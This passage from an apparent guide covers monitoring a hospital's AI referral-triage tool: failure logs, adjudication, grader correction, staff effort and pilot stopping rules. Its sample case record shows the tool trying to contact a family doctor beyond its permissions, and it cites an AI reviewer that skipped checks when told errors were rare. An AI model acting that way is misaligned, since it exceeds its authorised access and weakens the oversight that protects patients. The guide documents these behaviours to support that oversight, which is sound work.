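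Missing outputs can be hard to recognise. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about research papers that sometimes reported information as unavailable when it was plainly in the paper. Experts found these failures hard to diagnose because they had to compare the answer with the original document. Error definitions should specify what reviewers need to compare. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, sets seven categories of error in advance and defines a hallucination as content that the source documents do not support.

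The hospital also has to choose a unit for counting failures. An AI tool that screens bowel biopsies missed 4.4% of abnormal slides but 7.9% of abnormal cases, according to *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*. A manager who compared one tool's miss rate for slides with another's for cases could draw the wrong conclusion. The referral desk should count letters, so if a failed update leaves 60 letters unscored overnight, the record should show 60 missing outputs with one cause.

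Each failure record needs two entries for severity, the harm the error could have done and the harm it did. Most of the missed biopsies had not harmed the patient, often because samples from elsewhere in the bowel showed the disease. The same error could harm a later patient who has only one abnormal sample.

### The record for each case

| Field | Example for one letter |
|---|---|
| Input version | Two-page fax, received 9:02; text extracted from page one only |
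| Model and prompt version | Tool 2.3, instructions of 4 May, threshold 0.6 |
| Output | "Routine", score 0.31, at 9:04 |
| Tool calls | Looked up past appointments; tried to write to the family doctor and was refused |
| Human decision | Reader marked the letter urgent at 10:15, before seeing the output |
| Edit | "Routine" changed to "urgent"; reason given: second page missing |
| Outcome | Specialist confirmed an urgent problem nine days later |
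| Severity | Could have been serious; no actual harm |

This letter involves two failures: a wrong output that the reader corrected and an attempted action outside the tool's permissions. Without a record of the tool calls, the hospital would know only about the wrong output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures of AI agents are visible only in the *trajectory*, the full sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and responses. For example, an agent might correctly report that a patient has no appointment even though it looked up the wrong patient.

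Someone must be able to connect all these fields to the same event. Scout, a tool for searching patient records at Duke University's health system, links each task to a single user, patient record, response and set of citations (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). For tools that advise a person, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends also recording whether the person changed their mind after seeing the output and why they accepted or rejected it.

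A detailed log is a risk because it creates a second collection of medical letters, often less well protected than the first. The bank Nubank records the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every tool call by its customer-support AI agents. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the bank masks sensitive fields, sets retention periods to match its legal duties, and gives staff time-limited, audited access. It also removes or masks direct identifiers before using conversations for evaluation.

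The referral desk could store a case number in the log and keep the key to patients' names elsewhere. The letter can stay in the main record system if that system preserves the exact version the tool received. Otherwise the log needs a copy. Huo and colleagues suggest keeping trajectories at least until the rollout ends, but the hospital should also set a date for deleting them. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reports that of 247 studies of language models in health care, only two measured privacy protection and none measured security.

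### Why complaints and incident reports undercount

Waiting for reports is the easiest way to find failures, but it misses most of them. *Beyond Human Error* cites a review of medication errors, mostly from academic hospitals. Observers watching staff found 0.95 errors per patient per day, while voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02, a nearly 50-fold difference. These were human errors, and the ratio could be quite different for an AI tool, but the reasons for not reporting probably apply there too.

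Correcting a mistake is often quicker than reporting it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors that included 141 users of AI note-taking tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Filing an incident report for each one would take up much of a doctor's time. Staff may also avoid reporting mistakes because they expect blame. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* notes that in other safety-critical fields, recorded incident rates depend heavily on incentives and on whether people can report without punishment. A log that names the reader in every case could therefore reduce reporting if managers used it to discipline staff. Making reporting easier, for example by adding a "report a problem" button, can increase the number of reports even if the tool has not got worse.

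Users also can't report failures they don't notice. A patient whose urgent letter went into the routine queue knows only that the wait is long. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found almost no correlation between how often 1,000 popular medical chatbots hallucinated and how many positive or negative reviews they received. But the number of reviews of either kind almost exactly tracked the number of users, so review counts mostly measured popularity, which weakens this evidence.

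National reporting systems have similar gaps. Cohen (2025) examined the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse-event data for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system cannot properly assess their safety and effectiveness.

No published study seems to have compared the failures found by logs, staff reports and an independent audit of the same AI tool. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* probably comes closest. It describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 clinic notes. Physicians rated 356 of the notes, and the vendor measured how much text physicians edited. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* summarises the results. Physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they rated, hallucinations in 11.5%, and an error that could have caused serious harm in 5.3%. The median share of edited text was 9%, which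 could mean a few changes of style or one corrected dose. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error, and the editing figure would not have revealed them.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations with language models, along with users' notes on how things turned out, and found failures in 45 of the 194 conversations. A reader could recognise most of them only by reading the transcript and the note together, because an answer could look plausible and still miss what the user wanted. A staff report at the referral desk should therefore open the case record automatically, so that the reviewer has both the report and the record.

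### Errors that the reader and the tool share

People often audit a tool by reviewing the cases where it disagreed with a person. This is efficient because disagreements contain many errors, but it misses every case where both gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose the referral tool also answers yes or no to whether each letter has come to the right department. The reader answers the same question before seeing the tool's answer. Because there are only two possible answers, either the tool or the reader must be wrong when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. In four weeks they disagree on 200 of 4,000 letters. Reviewers examine all 200, plus a random tenth of the 3,800 agreements.

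| | Letters | Reviewed | Tool wrong in reviewed letters | Estimated tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and tool disagree | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Reader and tool agree | 3,800 | 380 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 4,000 | 580 | 122 | 140 |

Each error in the sample represents ten, so the estimate is 140 errors in 4,000 letters, or 3.5%. Counting only the disagreements would have given 3.0%. The difference matters because it represents 20 patients' letters that nobody questioned and that are still in the wrong place.

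An estimate scaled up from two errors is very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for two errors in 380 is 0.14% to 1.9%, or about 5 to 72 shared errors among the 3,800 agreements. The tool's error rate for these four weeks could therefore be anywhere from 3.1% to 4.8%. If the reviewers checked 1,520 agreements and found eight errors, the range would narrow to 10 to 39 shared errors, but at five minutes a letter, the reading would take 127 hours instead of 32.

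The sample becomes more important once readers see the tool's answer first. Suppose they then defer to it in half of the 120 cases where it is wrong, and nothing else changes. Sixty errors move from the disagreements to the agreements. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would measure a fall in the tool's error rate from 3.0% to 1.5%, although the tool makes as many errors as before and readers catch fewer of them.

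Hospitals often rely on comparisons like this. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing the AI's results with radiologists' written reports was a fairly common method, partly because it is simple. Ten of the participants were not yet monitoring their tools. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that radiologists agreed with an AI tool in 79.2% of 8,406 responses. That figure alone does not show who was right in the other 20.8%, or how often both were wrong.

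A tool that works without a reader produces no disagreements to review. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. For AI-drafted notes, *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI's, because a missing fact is much easier to notice when they have just written it down.

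There is little evidence about which of these methods works best. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described how to monitor medical AI, but only nine reported any testing or use of the method in a clinic. Some methods take little effort because they track changes in the tool's inputs or outputs and don't need correct answers for comparison. However, Andersen and colleagues warn that such changes have a highly unpredictable relation to actual performance. A sudden rise in "wrong department" answers is a good reason to review more letters, but it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

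### Deciding which answer was right

Adjudication is the review of a case by qualified people to settle the correct answer. The reviewers should see the letter without their colleague's answer or the tool's, and the hospital should mix cases where the two disagreed with cases where they agreed, so that reviewers cannot guess which is which. A reviewer who knows that a colleague and the tool agree will be reluctant to contradict both.

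Two reviewers should judge each letter independently, with a third to settle their differences. For the 580 letters, this takes about 97 hours, not counting the third reviewer's time. Nubank had three analysts judge every case and took the majority answer. Each analyst also had to explain the decision in writing, which makes it easier to see later why analysts disagreed.

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

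*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose each reviewer finds six errors in the 380 agreed letters, but only two of the errors are the same. They agree on 372 letters, or 97.9%. Two people who each marked six letters at random would agree on about 96.9%, so kappa is only 0.32. Gupta and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of high agreement. Kappa is often low when errors are rare, because a few disputes can lower it sharply, but here the disputes could also change the tool's estimated error rate. The count of two errors is correct only if the third reviewer rejected all eight disputed ones. If that person had upheld four, the sample would contain six errors, the estimate would rise to 60, and the tool's error rate would be 4.5%.

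Reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a test of AI for extracting hospital quality data in which the manual reviewer was wrong in four of the ten disagreements.

Some cases have no single right answer. A patient with two conditions might reasonably go to either of two departments, and Huo and colleagues note that an agent can give different but equally acceptable responses to the same request. Reviewers need the options "either answer is acceptable" and "the letter does not contain enough information", or they will pick an answer more or less at random. The hospital can then calculate the error rate twice, counting the unsettled cases first as correct and then as errors. If 20 of the 200 disagreements were unsettled, the two rates would differ by half a percentage point.

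### Automated graders

Because adjudication is slow, many organisations have a language model grade the output instead, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation. The grader can read every case, but its sensitivity and specificity are imperfect, and its mistakes distort the measured failure rate.

Suppose the referral tool drafts 4,000 replies to family doctors and 140 of them, or 3.5%, contain an error. The grader catches 90% of the bad replies and passes 90% of the good ones. It will flag 126 bad replies and 386 good ones, for a measured error rate of 12.8%, more than three times the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. In terms of errors, it is:

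*True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Here the formula gives (0.128 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, which is 3.5%. To use it, the hospital needs a *calibration set*, a group of replies that both people and the grader have judged, to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. When errors are rare, these estimates have to be very accurate. If the grader's specificity were 88% instead of 90%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of only 1.0%, and a calibration set with 200 good replies cannot reliably distinguish 88% from 90%. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 human-labelled cases to make that interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval that wide would be almost useless for a tool with an error rate near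 3.5%, so the grader is probably better used to choose which replies people should read.

The calibration may also stop being valid when the tool changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Correcting both models' results with one model's calibration can make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true difference. A hospital comparing two versions of its tool therefore needs human-judged cases from each.

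Nubank's graders were right in 73% to 89% of held-out cases on four tests, after a program had improved their instructions. On one test, the instructions staff first wrote by hand gave 69%, worse than the 78% the grader would have scored by always giving the more common answer. The improved instructions also made different language models agree with one another much more, with a kappa as high as 0.95 on a test where the bank's own grader was right 82% of the time. Agreement between graders is useful evidence that the instructions are clear, but graders can share a mistake. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used three language models to check 150 automatic failure labels and found a 77% match where a comparison was possible. It stated that this was not human validation and used the labels only to compare overall patterns.

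Tests with many artificial errors can also make a grader look more accurate than it would be on real reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, the best model found 51.2% of 127 errors in 200 reports, and 64.4% of its flags were correct. Real reports have far fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a program for catching mix-ups of left and right. Its performance was much worse on real reports, where at most about 1.5% contained such a mistake, than on a balanced artificial test.

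The case record should include the grader's own version number, and people should regularly recheck a sample of the grader's decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends both, and suggests first running the grader silently on live cases. If the grader is an outside service, the hospital is sending it patients' letters, so the privacy rules for the log must also cover the grader.

### Turning failures into tests

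A recorded failure can become a test for the next version of the tool. The evaluators save the original input, describe an acceptable response, and run the new version on that input. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often inspect an agent's trajectory to find a fault but rarely turn what they learn into an automatic check. For the faxed letter above, the test should require the tool to report that a page is missing and not try to contact the family doctor. If the test checked only for the word "urgent", the tool could pass by guessing.

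A language model may respond differently to the same input, so the evaluators should run every test repeatedly. If a fault occurs in 30% of runs, an unrepaired tool has a 70% chance of passing a single run, but less than a 3% chance of passing ten in a row.

At Nubank, when a grader finds that an agent skipped a step such as checking an address, the team traces the failure to one component of the agent's instructions, changes that component and tests again. Gupta and colleagues say that such a narrow change does not require retesting all the instructions. Skipping the full retest saves time but seems risky where errors can hurt people, because a reworded prompt may change the tool's behaviour on unrelated cases. The referral desk should rerun its whole collection of tests, which takes little effort once they are automatic.

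It should also withhold some failures from the developers. Otherwise, they could adjust the tool to handle all 122 letters that reviewers found it got wrong without improving it on new ones. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* likewise recommends reusing disputed cases for training only with independent validation, and warns against fitting a tool too closely to one hospital's data. A collection of old failures, like the difficult letters set aside for stress tests, cannot provide an error rate.

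Feedback from users is a poor substitute for these checks. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a tool whose developers repaired faults that clinicians reported. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, which the paper interprets as consistent with the repairs having worked. Clinicians could also have grown tired of reporting errors. The monthly percentages are rough because there were only 107 comments in total. Rerunning the inputs that failed in September on the December version would have tested the repairs more directly.

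## Measuring human effort

Finding the tool's failures takes a lot of staff time. In the example above, two reviewers needed about 97 hours to judge 580 letters, more than the 83 hours the desk's readers spend on a whole week's letters. A hospital that times only the readers could therefore report a saving while its staff work longer hours overall.

### What to count

A reader using the tool has to check its output and correct its errors. A false alarm takes time even if the reader dismisses it, because they have to search the letter for a problem that isn't there. Doubtful letters go to a senior colleague, whose time also counts. Other people supervise the tool by reviewing samples, planting errors, testing updates and dealing with the supplier.

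The easiest work to miss is work that moves to somebody else. I.M. Matters (2025), a magazine for doctors, describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafts notes on patient visits and a virtual scribe reviews and finishes them. The researchers measured, among other things, how much the clinicians worked in the evenings and at weekends. That figure would not include the scribes' paid hours.

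The people who do the extra work an AI system requires sometimes get nothing in return. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool at Duke University's health system for identifying heart-attack patients who did not need intensive care. It would have relieved the intensive care unit, but emergency doctors had to type in the data, and they overwhelmingly ignored it. For Duke's sepsis warning system, the hospital trained nurses for the new role of watching the application and telephoning emergency doctors about high-risk patients. This may well be a good use of nurses' time, but an evaluation that timed only the doctors would leave it out.

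Timing the whole job also matters. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation in which an AI note-taker cut documentation time by 69%. Whole consultations, including time to review and edit the notes, were slightly shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### The net saving per case

The basic calculation is:

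*Net minutes saved per case = old time − review time − (share of cases needing correction × correction time) − oversight time per case*

Without the tool, each letter takes the referral desk five minutes. Suppose that with the tool, a reader takes two minutes to check the output, one letter in five needs a four-minute correction, and oversight adds one minute per letter. The net saving is 5 − 2 − (0.2 × 4) − 1 = 1.2 minutes per letter, or 20 hours a week at 1,000 letters a week. A manager who subtracted only the checking time would expect to save 50 hours a week.

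| Situation | Review | Corrections | Oversight | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Half the letters need correction | 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each check takes a minute longer | 3 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The pilot covers only 200 letters a week | 2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 5 | −2.8 |

The last row assumes that the hospital spends the same 17 hours a week on oversight however many letters the tool handles. This is roughly right for some tasks, since a blind review of 200 letters takes 17 hours whether they come from 1,000 letters or 200. A small pilot can therefore lose time even if the full service would save it, and the hospital should calculate the result for both the pilot's volume and the full service's.

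Review time also limits how much a better model can help. If the referral tool never made a mistake, the desk would still spend three minutes per letter on review and oversight and could save at most two minutes on each. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if nothing needs fixing. The GDPval paper reports a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times when the expert also redoes the failures. Models newer than GPT-5 probably fail less often, but that would not raise the 3.6 limit unless their work was also quicker to check.

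The formula leaves out errors that nobody catches. Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per case by the extra uncaught errors per case, which gives a *break-even defect cost*. If the desk saves 1.2 minutes per letter but sends four more letters per 1,000 to the wrong department, the result is 1.2 ÷ 0.004 = 300 minutes. The tool then saves time overall only if each misdirected letter takes less than five hours to put right. This works for clerical mistakes, but staff hours don't measure the harm to an urgent patient whose letter the desk misses.

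### Asking staff

The easiest way to measure time saved is to ask people, but their answers can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Those tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed, after many hours of using the tools, will probably stay relevant for longer.

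Office workers' estimates have similar weaknesses. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) evaluated a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for emails, documents and meetings, among 3,549 staff. About 63% of the users who answered its survey said they saved at least half an hour a day. By comparing users' answers with those of staff without Copilot, DWP estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

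The 19-minute figure depends heavily on one adjustment. The raw difference was 10 minutes, and it rose only to 11 after DWP allowed for grade, age, job and similar factors. It reached 19 when DWP also allowed for interest in AI, reasoning that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway. But the survey asked about people's earlier interest only after they had used Copilot, which may have influenced their answers. The figure also seems to be an average across eight types of task rather than a daily total. The estimates for each type range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to more than two and a half hours, so 19 minutes per person is not a suitable figure for a staffing plan.

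DWP at least had a comparison group. It notes that a larger government experiment, which reported a saving of 26 minutes a day among 20,000 civil servants, had none. Some of DWP's interviewees said that checking the output had cancelled out the time saved.

A diary can reduce some of these problems because people record each task soon after doing it. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if staff did not use the output. They also counted it as a loss if staff did the task only because they had Copilot, since a summary that nobody would have written by hand saves no time.

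The department found small savings on most tasks but no evidence that they had made staff more productive. Only 32% of the participants returned a diary, so the department may have missed effects in either direction. But small savings scattered through the day can easily go unused. At the referral desk, the saving comes as 1.2 minutes between one letter and the next. To use the 20 hours a week, the hospital would have to give readers other work in longer blocks of time, and it might want to keep some of those hours in reserve for days when the tool is down.

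### Logs and observers

Computer logs record how long people spend on a task without relying on their memory or enthusiasm. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot of an AI note-taker in which most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey included every participant, while the log analysis included only heavy users. That should have made the logged saving look larger, so the clinicians probably did overestimate the time they saved.

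Logs can also mismeasure effort, because a record may stay open while the doctor talks to a patient, and a phone call about a wrong note isn't logged. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a study in Singapore that used trained observers instead, partly because time stamps may not reflect the real work. The observers watched 169 consultations and found that documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes. Observation can catch interruptions and help from colleagues, but it takes a lot of labor (the Singapore study needed five observers for nine clinicians), and people may work differently while being timed.

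Neither method can show what would have happened without the tool. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study in which the time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for users of an AI note-taker. It also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users in the same setting, so the tool might account for only 0.2 minutes of the users' 0.5-minute drop.

A larger study avoided this mistake by comparing changes among 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI note-takers with changes among colleagues who did not. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. The difference is within the margin of error, but some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other work in the same system.

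Comparisons are also unreliable if staff choose when to use the tool. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency doctors spent 73 seconds less per patient on documentation when they used an AI note-taker, after adjustment for differences between patients. But the doctors chose case by case whether to use it, and they may have preferred it for patients whose notes would be simple.

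### Random assignment

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI note-takers, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual practice for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while those with DAX Copilot did not clearly save time. According to the trade magazine 24x7, time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a net difference of 23 seconds, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes.

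The doctors used the tools in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other 70%, it saved over a minute per note when they used it. A manager planning staffing needs the lower average across all visits, because it includes those for which doctors did not want the tool. Both groups with a note-taker also reported less strain. Consultant360, a medical news site, summarises a second randomised trial that found less exhaustion and less time on notes. A hospital might reasonably buy a note-taker to reduce strain and exhaustion, even if it saved hardly any time.

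The result can differ between tasks in the same office. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland worked on a document and a data analysis. In the trial, AI could improve performance considerably, but the benefit depended on the task. A trial of urgency flags at the referral desk would therefore be a poor guide to the time saved by draft replies.

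METR has found it increasingly hard to run such trials with programmers. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR believes the true benefit is probably larger, because the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most.

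Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

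Effort is easier to measure at the referral desk, because the letters come from outside and readers cannot hold back the ones they would hate to sort by hand. A computer can randomly choose which letters readers see with the tool's output. The evaluators should then analyse each letter in the group the computer assigned it to, even if the reader ignored the output.

The hospital also has to decide which average to report. Lijo reanalysed METR's first experiment and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24% on the same 246 tasks, depending on the average used. Suppose nine letters take two minutes each and a tenth takes 32, an average of five. With the tool, the short letters take three minutes each and the long one takes 14. Nine of the ten letters now take longer, but the total, which the hospital needs for staffing, falls from 50 minutes to 41.

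### Timing a sample during shadow running

Shadow running gives no measure of the effort needed to review the tool's output, because the readers never see any. Staff at the desk still spend five minutes on each letter, and the tool appears to need no human effort apart from the evaluators'. A hospital could finish a successful shadow run without knowing three of the four numbers it has to subtract.

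The evaluators can estimate sorting times with and without the tool from a timed sample. Near the end of the shadow period, they draw 200 letters at random from those the desk has already sorted. Readers who did not handle these letters the first time sort 100 with the tool's output and 100 without it, while someone times them. At the expected speeds, this takes about 13 hours. Waiting until the end protects the comparison with unaided readers. To measure oversight time, the evaluators can have supervisors log their hours.

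If 20 of the 100 letters with output need correction, the 95% interval for the true share is about 13% to 29%. With the other numbers unchanged, the net saving would be between 0.8 and 1.5 minutes per letter, or 14 to 24 hours a week. The true range is wider, because the review and correction times are estimates too. Readers who know they are being timed may also hurry or take extra care. Still, before any live letter depends on the tool, the sample can show whether the likely saving is nearer to 20 hours a week or to zero.

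### When output grows faster than review

The formula assumes that enough people are available to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when there are too few. They studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

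The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

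The company met its target, which did not measure any of this. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality, since the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. But this coarse test would miss many faults, especially ones that take months to appear. The developers also chose when to start using AI, and estimates of its average effect on their output range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

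A similar squeeze at the referral desk could look like an improvement. Suppose the hospital extends the tool to three more departments of the same size without adding to its 17 hours of oversight a week. Oversight per letter falls from one minute to 15 seconds, and the net saving given by the formula rises from 1.2 to 1.95 minutes. Most of this gain comes from checking each letter less. The hospital should therefore set a minimum amount of review per 1,000 letters and plan the staff for that review before expanding the tool.

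### Why effort may change after the pilot

People get better at using AI with practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months. The researchers cannot fully separate the effect of practice from improvements in the models over the same period, but a six-week pilot would have missed most of the gain whatever the cause. Penda's clinicians also changed little in their first month with AI Consult. Novelty can have the opposite effect, as people use a new tool eagerly for a few weeks and then lose interest.

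Pilots often have help that disappears later. Duke's innovation institute assigns its own project managers to the teams it funds, to observe the work, define the measures and drive the project forward. This is a sensible way to get a tool working, but a department that adopts the tool later may have nobody to do those jobs. The hospital should log the hours of project staff and the supplier's engineers separately, then decide which of them the desk will still need in a year.

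Another problem is that volunteers may not be typical of staff. DWP's Copilot users had much more experience of AI than their colleagues and were much more interested in it. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly selected staff, a simple precaution that other organisations could copy. If the referral desk has only six readers, it can include all of them.

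Falling vigilance is harder to detect because it makes the calculated saving look larger. If readers come to trust the tool and check each letter for one minute instead of two, the saving rises from 1.2 minutes to 2.2, even if they now miss errors they used to catch. Lijo tested this effect with an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions said that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may react less sharply, but automation bias is a reason to expect a similar effect.

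The evaluators should compare review times with the share of planted errors that readers catch. If reviews get faster and readers still catch as many errors, the readers have probably become more skilled. If they catch fewer, the extra time saved comes from skipped checks. The hospital can repeat the timed sample after three months and again after nine, when the project staff have left, and base its long-term staffing on those results.

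## Setting the limits of a pilot and deciding when to advance, pause or stop

A hospital that plans to repeat its measurements after nine months has to protect patients in the meantime. Hospitals usually do this with a short document that sets the pilot's limits and the conditions that would end it. The hospital should finish this document before the first reader sees a flag, because people tend to judge a poor result more kindly once they have put months of work into a tool.

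### The pilot document

For a first assistive pilot at the referral desk, the main entries might be these.

| Limit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Eligible cases | Typed letters about adults from two clinics, about 200 a week |
| Site and people | One desk, four trained readers |
| Dates | Eight weeks; the flags switch off on the last day unless the hospital renews the pilot |
| Permissions | The tool may flag a letter, and has no login for booking appointments or writing to anyone |
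| Affected cases | At most 1,600 letters in total, and at most 400 that specialists have not yet checked |
| Version | Tool 2.3, instructions of 4 May, threshold 0.6 |
| Stopping | Any reader may switch off the flags; only the clinical lead may switch them on again |
| Next decision | Criteria for advancing, holding or going back, with a date and the names of those who decide |

The limit on unchecked letters is easy to forget. Without it, if specialists take six weeks to confirm which patients were urgent, the desk will have handled another six weeks of letters the same way by the time it discovers a problem. With a limit of 400, the pilot has to wait whenever checking falls more than two weeks behind.

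Stopping should be easier than restarting. If a reader switches off the flags by mistake, the desk loses a little convenience, but the readers can still sort every letter. Leaving a faulty tool on for another week could harm a patient.

Each exclusion protects some patients but limits what the hospital learns. If the pilot covers only typed letters about adults, its results cannot justify using the tool on faxes or on letters about children.

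### How much a clean run can prove

A small pilot limits the harm a bad tool can do, but having few cases also limits how well the hospital can show that a tool is safe. Even a run with no failures is hard to interpret. By the *rule of three*, if a tool has no failures in 100 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 3% (3 divided by the number of cases).

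Let p be the tool's true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand clean referrals support a failure rate below 0.3%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean cases. The whole desk handles that many letters in 30 weeks, but a pilot that takes 200 a week would need nearly three years.

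A failure or two does not make the data useless, but it raises the limit.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the true rate | Limit after 1,000 cases | Cases needed to support less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 63,000 |

The rule is easy to misuse, mostly by using the wrong n. If the hospital wants to know how often the desk misses an urgent patient, n is the number of urgent letters. A thousand letters contain about 20 urgent ones, and if the desk misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 14%. The whole eight-week pilot would include about 32 urgent letters, which could lower the limit only to about 9%, even with no misses. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the reviewers find only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

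An organisation that requires a pilot with no errors should expect to reject some tools whose true error rate it would have accepted. A tool that makes an average of one error in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. A tool with a tenth of that error rate still has about a one-in-four chance of failing.

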